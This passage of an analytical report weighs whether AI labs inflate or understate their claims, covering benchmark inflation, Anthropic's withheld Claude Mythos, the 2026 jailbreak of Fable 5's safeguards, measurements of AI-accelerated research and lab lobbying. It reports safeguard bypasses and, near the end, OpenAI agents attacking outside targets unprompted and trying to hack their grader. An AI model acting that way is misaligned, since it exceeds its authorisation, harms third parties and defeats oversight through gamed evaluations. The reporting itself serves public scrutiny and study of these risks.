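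Honest staff can also inflate a company's results if they examine bad scores more closely than good ones. OpenAI investigated the harness because it was puzzled by the 7.8% score. It found a flaw, and wrote that it had traced earlier surprisingly low public scores to the same cause. A company has much less reason to look for a mistake in a surprisingly good result, such as the Erdős claim by OpenAI's Kevin Weil.

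Competition also encourages companies to inflate their results. If rivals enter ten versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish the best score, a company that enters only one will look worse than it is. Google and Meta were both trying to catch up when they made their claims, and both needed to win over customers and software developers. A desire to influence regulation explains little in these cases, since a video of a chatbot recognising drawings would not obviously make any law more or less likely.

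The penalties were uneven. Google had a few days of bad press, and The Decoder reported doubts among developers and Google's own employees. OpenAI suffered no visible harm over ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize now publishes the kind of score the company had asked for alongside its own. Meta suffered more, because anyone could see the public version in 32nd place. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" afterwards. Llama 4 had also disappointed its users, so the altered results can't fully explain what happened to Meta.

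According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, his staff may have misled him too. A leader who repeats such figures in good faith is not inflating them, but the public still hears an inflated number.

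## Claude Mythos, 2026: a model held back for four months

Anyone could download Llama 4 and see that it fell short of its advertised score, but outsiders usually can't check a lab's claim that its model is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic made such a claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Outsiders could test much of this claim because Anthropic gave the model to dozens of organisations.

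### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, which it had never done before, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

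Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

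Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document containing the details. The document can't be worked out from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April.

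Anthropic's claim about the model's danger was also fairly narrow, and it included details that a company that only wanted to frighten people would have left out. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, and that it still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, including the risk that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

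On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. In the public version, Fable 5, separate programs watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity limits. Anthropic had released the model's general abilities to the public while still withholding the skill it had warned about, and Bloomberg Government headlined its report *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

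The first general release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's top investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then banned foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic treated this as a ban on the models themselves and withdrew them. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

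Three days before the ban, Anthropic had called its safeguards robust enough for a general release. It had reported that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a method that bypasses all of a model's safeguards. Amazon's discovery shows how soon a capable tester could find a weakness that alarmed the government, but it doesn't disprove Anthropic's report, because the weakness may have been narrower than a universal jailbreak.

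### What outside testers found

The most useful independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked AI's hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges that require breaking into a practice system. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

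AISI tested the model on practice networks that had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. The test therefore shows what the model could do to a poorly protected organisation, but not how it would fare against a well-protected one. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* found in the same results "a more nuanced picture than the hype might imply". That is a fair criticism of the press coverage, but Anthropic's own claim was mainly about finding and exploiting software flaws, which the simulated attacks only partly tested.

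AISI's forecasts also proved too low. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that pace, according to The Decoder's article on a newer version of Mythos, *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a new trend or a single event.

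METR, the research group behind the time-horizon measure, had trouble measuring Mythos Preview. It tested an early version in March and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few chance results would shift the estimate a great deal. The tasks did not test hacking, so the result supports Anthropic's claim of a large general advance more than its claim about danger.

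The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* also describes how companies used the model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that three weeks of analysis with the latest AI models had matched a year of manual testing. But the company was a Glasswing partner and sells protection against the attacks it was describing, and its claim also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and an ordinary Claude model. Mozilla's account is more credible because the company, which makes the Firefox browser, had to fix the flaws itself. It used Mythos Preview to look for flaws and fixed 423 security issues in April 2026, a record for the company, though the total may include flaws found in other ways.

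By September the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, by Anthropic's count. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer fixes it and users install the fix, so the count is a better measure of the model's skill than of safety gained. Some security specialists worried about this extra work. In *Mythos or mirage*, on the blog of Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) warned of a "hidden burden" and wrote that a reality check had usually followed enthusiasm for earlier waves of machine learning in security.

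On this evidence, Anthropic did not inflate the model's ability in any important way. The severity of the danger is less certain. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Nobody could test what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model without safeguards.

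### How soon others caught up

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did slightly better than Mythos in similar simulated attacks on companies. So for part of the four months, Anthropic was holding back an ability that a rival had already released. This could mean that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought, that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or that harm takes more than a few weeks to appear. In any case, Anthropic's restraint could protect software owners only until another company reached the same level.

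The next case was more worrying because anyone could download and run the model. Zhipu, a Chinese company whose founder had warned in January that the gap with the American labs might be widening, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment ranking it first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that the model had strong cyber abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

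Anthropic had an interest in that finding. It sells a competing model, and a warning about an unguarded Chinese one supports the policies it favours. But the government's assessment also supports the finding, and the result confirms Anthropic's forecast in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. The government's assessment came a little over five months after the announcement. Palo Alto Networks had first predicted that attackers would have comparable tools within six months, and later expected them sooner.

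### The argument that danger sells

Critics explained the April announcement without relying on any of these tests. The Decoder, for example, described calling a model "too dangerous" to release as a PR tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2. The argument is older than Mythos. In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the Los Angeles Times published *Afraid of AI?*, whose subtitle claimed that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it.

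Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful case that warnings about AI can also serve as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology capable of causing human extinction would fit that description. He jokes that a technology able to end civilisation should have no trouble with a few office emails. He does not accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the risks can be real and a warning can still be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the person giving it means to advertise.

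*Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), published three days after the Mythos announcement, applies the argument to system cards. These look like the list of side effects on a medicine, but companies publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included one alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and help that people had given it, and well-known authors repeated the story. The article calls this "the best advertising money can't buy". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes furthest, treating the companies' promotion of fear, uncertainty and doubt as a way to manufacture public trust.

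Serazio's argument fits Mythos even better than the extinction warnings he discusses. Unlike the power to end civilisation, skill at finding security flaws is something customers can buy, so Anthropic's warning also described a product. Amazon Web Services promoted the withheld model to its customers on the day of the announcement. Its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) called the model "a fundamentally new model class" with state-of-the-art abilities in security, coding and complex reasoning.

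The Mythos case is evidence against the claim that companies invent or exaggerate dangers. AISI, Mozilla and others found that the model could do roughly what Anthropic had described. The claim also makes few predictions that could fail, because critics can call a lab's warning an advertisement and its silence a cover-up. A useful version would have to predict something specific, such as that a company's danger claims will be vaguer or further from the test results when it is raising money.

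Warnings can also be bad for business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because attacks using it could threaten the financial system. When he heard that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, he already had reason to take it seriously, partly because of Anthropic's public warnings. Jassy had stressed that he was worried about every leading lab's models, but only Anthropic's had to come off the market. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, and Nolan describes the export controls as an existential threat to the company. Anthropic almost certainly did not plan on this, so the episode is weak evidence about its motives in April, but it does show that frightening people is a risky way to advertise.

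### Amodei's nine decisions

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic after its draft AI safety bill leaked to the press. Amodei himself replied on 21 October 2026 with a list of nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer and hurt Anthropic commercially. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one, so the table adds benefits that a suspicious reader could point to.

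| Decision | Possible cost | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political hostility when AI rules were unpopular | Rules that large companies can afford |
| Strict limits on biology questions | Frustrated customers, whom rivals court | Less risk of a disaster involving its models |
| Delaying Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity and prominent partners |
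| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little, for an essay alone | Influence on new rules |
| A dispute with the Pentagon over its contract | Hostility within the Trump administration | A reputation for principle |
| Support for export controls | Hard to see from outside | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Less copying of its models |
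| Detailed reports on its models' risks | Material for critics | Trust |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $48 billion, if valued as in June | Goodwill before the share listing |

The decisions don't carry equal weight, because giving away shares and turning away customers cost a lot of money whatever the motive, while publishing an essay costs almost nothing. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of the Mythos delay's effect: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

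Calvin had made a list of nine items too, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. The new version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals, and later retreated from the letter. In that case, the company best known for warning about AI had played down a problem with its own model. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the new policy as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

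Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic gave up a great deal in the nine decisions and does not think any was a scheme, but believes that other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced several of them. People with a case to make also chose what went on both lists, so comparing the lists' lengths settles nothing. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", also limits the sacrifices. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders, so he has a reason to give up part of a lead but not all of it.

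### What the delay cost

Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. That is not long by industry standards, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic would have needed some of the 15 weeks for testing anyway. The delay is clearest in the nine weeks after 7 April, when the model was good enough for the partners to use but Anthropic still kept it from everyone else.

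Anthropic didn't give up all its sales in those nine weeks. It promised the partners up to $100 million of free use and planned to charge them afterwards at 2.5 times the price it later set for Fable 5. It may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. Even in June, it included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until capacity grew. Judging by its price, Mythos Preview was probably more expensive to run. Anthropic mainly lost time in the lead, which mattered once GPT-5.5 came out.

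A delay is also a poor signal because a company gives up far more sales by withholding an extraordinary model than an ordinary one. Withholding is therefore cheaper for a company that is bluffing, unless an honest company avoids enough lawsuits and blame to make up the difference.

Giving outsiders access to the model is better evidence of Anthropic's honesty than the delay, because it was much harder to fake. Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which had the staff to notice if it was ordinary, and to government testers who had no product to sell. If it had been ordinary, one of them would probably have found out within weeks, and the company's reputation would have suffered just before its share listing. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced a general pause on 30 November. That pause could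 turn out to be a stronger signal if it lasts while rivals keep releasing models.

Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos in 2026 sounded much like OpenAI's for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, but the evidence was very different. OpenAI listed misuses its staff could imagine and had tested few of them, while Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had confirmed and repaired. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, also contrasts a general precaution in 2019 with a specific danger in 2026, though his prediction of "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos goes beyond what AISI's tests on undefended networks can support. Both head starts were short. Shevlane put the real delay for GPT-2 at four to seven months, and open-weight models needed about five to approach Mythos. Defenders used those months in 2026 to repair software, whereas the field had spent the GPT-2 delay arguing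 about whether there was a danger.

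## How fast AI speeds up AI research: reports by Anthropic and Google in 2026

Outsiders could test how well Claude Mythos broke into computers because Anthropic let dozens of organisations use it. They have no similar way to test AI research acceleration, which is how much faster AI progresses when AI systems do part of the research, because the evidence is in unreleased models, internal test scores and the daily work of a company's staff. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported on it in 2026 and gave different answers. Anthropic's report is the clearest documented case of a possible understatement, because the research group METR read both the public and private versions.

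### Two versions of one risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim on 14 August. Anthropic also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

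The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

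In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The public sentence was probably true but incomplete. Anthropic's best guess was below two, and its staff suspected that even this was too high. But they also knew that the real figure might be above two, and the public report left this out. Anthropic therefore slightly downplayed what its evidence supported.

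### What the factor of two triggers

A small gap mattered because Anthropic had tied promises to the number. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets two tests for AI that automates research. Anthropic meets the first if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

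Anthropic meets the second test, "dramatic acceleration", if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The earlier rate must be the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

In the policy's example of doubling, computing power triples in an ordinary year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, so a year's progress is ninefold. At double the rate, Anthropic would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold advance. By the same arithmetic, a factor of 1.97 would give about a 76-fold advance, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell 76 from 81.

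Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and internal teams that outperform bug-bounty hunters at finding holes in its safeguards. Much of this is in a roadmap whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

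Two obligations are firmer. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and let the reviewer publish criticism. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This second obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it was unlikely to apply in 2026, when OpenAI and Google were releasing models of similar strength.

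Crossing the threshold would have had more serious consequences before the February 2026 policy change, because Anthropic's original rules required a pause if protections were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Besides comparing two documents, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. It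 did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. This limit matters because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a test with a clear right answer doesn't measure that.

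The public evidence relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. The result depends heavily on which models the analyst includes and how the analyst treats test difficulty.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku | About 1.7 |
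| One indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

The two system-card figures come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI. He points out that someone who looks only at the released models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. A company can thus lead outsiders to underestimate its progress by not releasing its best models.

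METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would distort the comparison. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the speed-up.

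*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

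### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that a figure of 12 does not contradict a figure of 2. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

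Cotra points out that researchers improve algorithms, but much of AI progress comes from buying more computers. In the example from Anthropic's policy, AI advances 81-fold in a year while computing power still only triples, so algorithms must improve 27-fold. That is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic research has to run three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their labour and the computers for experiments matter equally, and the computers grow no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she estimates that it would take about ten times the labour.

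Her figure is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. For simplicity, she assumed that labour and computers matter equally, and a different split would change the answer a great deal. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed, which METR has found difficult to measure by survey. Early in 2026 Amodei had estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by only 15–20%. If both his estimate and METR's were right, the effect grew several-fold in well under a year.

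### From "may imminently meet" to met

In early November, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra. The statement was in its S-1, the filing required for its planned share listing. On 6 November, after reading METR's public assessment alongside the policy, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

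Four days later Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's models can hardly have changed much in just over a week. METR's assessment came out between the two versions and probably prompted the change, though lawyers may have had other reasons for it, since false statements in the document carry legal penalties. The policy's threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling, so the company could declare it met without withdrawing its August statement that research was not yet twice as fast.

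Anthropic had a fair argument for basing its case on what it expected to happen. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest extended rate of progress before AI helped much. If the slow stretch lowered METR's baseline, the ratio under the policy's test would be below two. But METR's best estimate was that progress had already sped up by a factor of about two, and Anthropic had said in a private report in August that a factor above two was plausible.

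### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

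On 29 November The News International published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief. He called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true, because AI can do much of the work without raising the rate of progress. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, a lab needs more labour every year just to keep its pace, and AI may have supplied that labour. Programming is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what Anthropic's code output implies about research speed. According to the discussion of his model, if programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace or shorten the other half, even instant programming can at most double their output.

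The two statements are harder to reconcile on the cause of the gains. In October Google attributed its best model to computers and investment, but within two months Google DeepMind's chief gave much of the credit to AI. He may have meant newer work, or the pace of releases, which the interview's headline stresses (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). A lab can release models more often without making more progress in a year. Interview answers are also usually checked less than written reports, and by late November the claim that AI was building AI had become a sign of being a leading lab. The October report is therefore the better evidence of what Google had measured.

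Google's finding does not refute Anthropic's either, because the two companies use different indexes and may have progressed at different speeds. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit an industry that accelerated less than Anthropic did. But Google uses its own index, so outsiders can't tell whether a measure like METR's would also have shown a speed-up at Google.

### Why Anthropic's public wording was lower

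Measurement error explains part of the August wording. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's defensible estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly triple speed. Few outsiders had expected a large speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so "significantly faster" was a stronger claim than many experts would have made. But the same uncertainty applied to both versions of the report, and only the private one described it.

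Carelessness that favored reassurance is a better explanation of that difference, and it had a precedent. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, partly from an internal survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of catastrophe from that model or weaker ones automating research was very low. In May, METR objected that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

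METR also objected in May that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. Anthropic had corrected this gap by August, when it reported on that possibility, but its public summary was again more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Two reports are too few to establish a habit. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks Anthropic concedes several of his objections in the August text without changing its conclusions.

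The company could also defend its wording as scientific caution. Its central estimate was below two and it suspected that estimate was too high, so a careful researcher might well decline to announce a doubling. But caution in a safety report means giving more weight to the plausible upper end of the range than to the best guess, because readers want to know whether a dangerous threshold might have been passed.

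Secrecy is a strong explanation for what Anthropic held back from METR's assessment but a weak one for the wording in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's stated motive is believable, but it is also convenient, since outsiders can't see whether the hidden evidence was commercially valuable or merely embarrassing.

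But writing "about two" instead of "not yet two" would have revealed almost nothing to rivals about methods, and Anthropic let METR publish that figure in November. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose where a redaction mattered to those conclusions. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier review of the misalignment section of the August report, over which Anthropic held a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.

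Anthropic had little reason to keep the number under two to avoid triggering its own policy. Most of the measures it would have triggered were plans the company had already announced, the duty to delay applied only to a clear leader, and METR was about to provide an outside review anyway. This most damaging reading is still possible, because the figure was just short of a line that Anthropic had drawn itself, and no outsider could see how close it was. But METR's staff had started work at the company on 12 August, two days before the press covered the report, and a company trying to hide its figure would have had little reason to let in people who would read the private version. Anthropic also did not conceal the general trend. In June it had said that AI was already speeding up AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*,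 and in September Amodei gave that as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

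## The calls for regulation in 2023 and for a slowdown in 2026

When Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, critics already had the explanation that AI companies ask for rules to hold back competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to regulate them to their own advantage. The suspicion dates from 2023, when Altman asked for rules.

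### Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the AI industry would do significant harm to the world. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them.

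A week later, in London, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In June, TIME revealed that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials to soften the Act. The company had argued in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a classification that would have brought heavy legal obligations. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

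The two positions can be reconciled. Altman told the senators that licences were meant for much stronger future systems, while the European paper concerned a model already on sale. But his company worked to weaken rules that were about to become law, while the rules he asked for were hypothetical and would have applied later. He testified five weeks before TIME published the paper.

In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous" for America's lead, which was nearly the opposite of what he had proposed two years earlier. If he had wanted licences in order to shut out rivals, he should have wanted them more in 2025, when OpenAI had more strong competitors. The reversal makes more sense if his 2023 proposal was talk that committed OpenAI to nothing. There was no bill to license AI then, so he could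 look responsible by asking for one without OpenAI giving anything up. He may also have changed his mind, because Washington had become hostile to AI rules and Chinese labs had become serious competitors.

### SB 1047 and the technology giants

In 2024, AI companies disagreed over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could also have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his company, xAI. Governor Gavin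 Newsom vetoed it.

Three of the largest companies opposed the bill, even though it spared small companies and so should have appealed to large ones hoping to use regulation against start-ups.

Later that year the journalist Garrison Lovely compiled what the heads of the most valuable technology companies had said about the risk of human extinction. Most had dismissed it or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only one of them who had said outright that AI could end humanity, although Sundar Pichai of Google had named losing control of the technology as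 a possible downside.

Lovely argued that if warnings of extinction were profitable, more technology industry leaders would be giving them. This is a good argument against the idea of a plot by the whole industry, but it is weaker when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. The technology giants earn most of their money from chips, online shopping, advertising and office software, and gain little by frightening people about AI. A lab whose only product is the model has more to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful technology in the world. The giants also had an interest in appearing calm because they wanted to avoid regulation.

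Lovely also found that the lab leaders who had warned about AI softened their warnings as their companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay about superintelligence did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. A month later Amodei published a long essay on the good AI could do, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributed the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but said the leaders' views might have changed with the evidence.

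### September 2026

In September 2026 both men expressed more alarm in public, although their companies were larger than ever and preparing to list on the stock market. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He called for a pause in development and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives".

A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar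 swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

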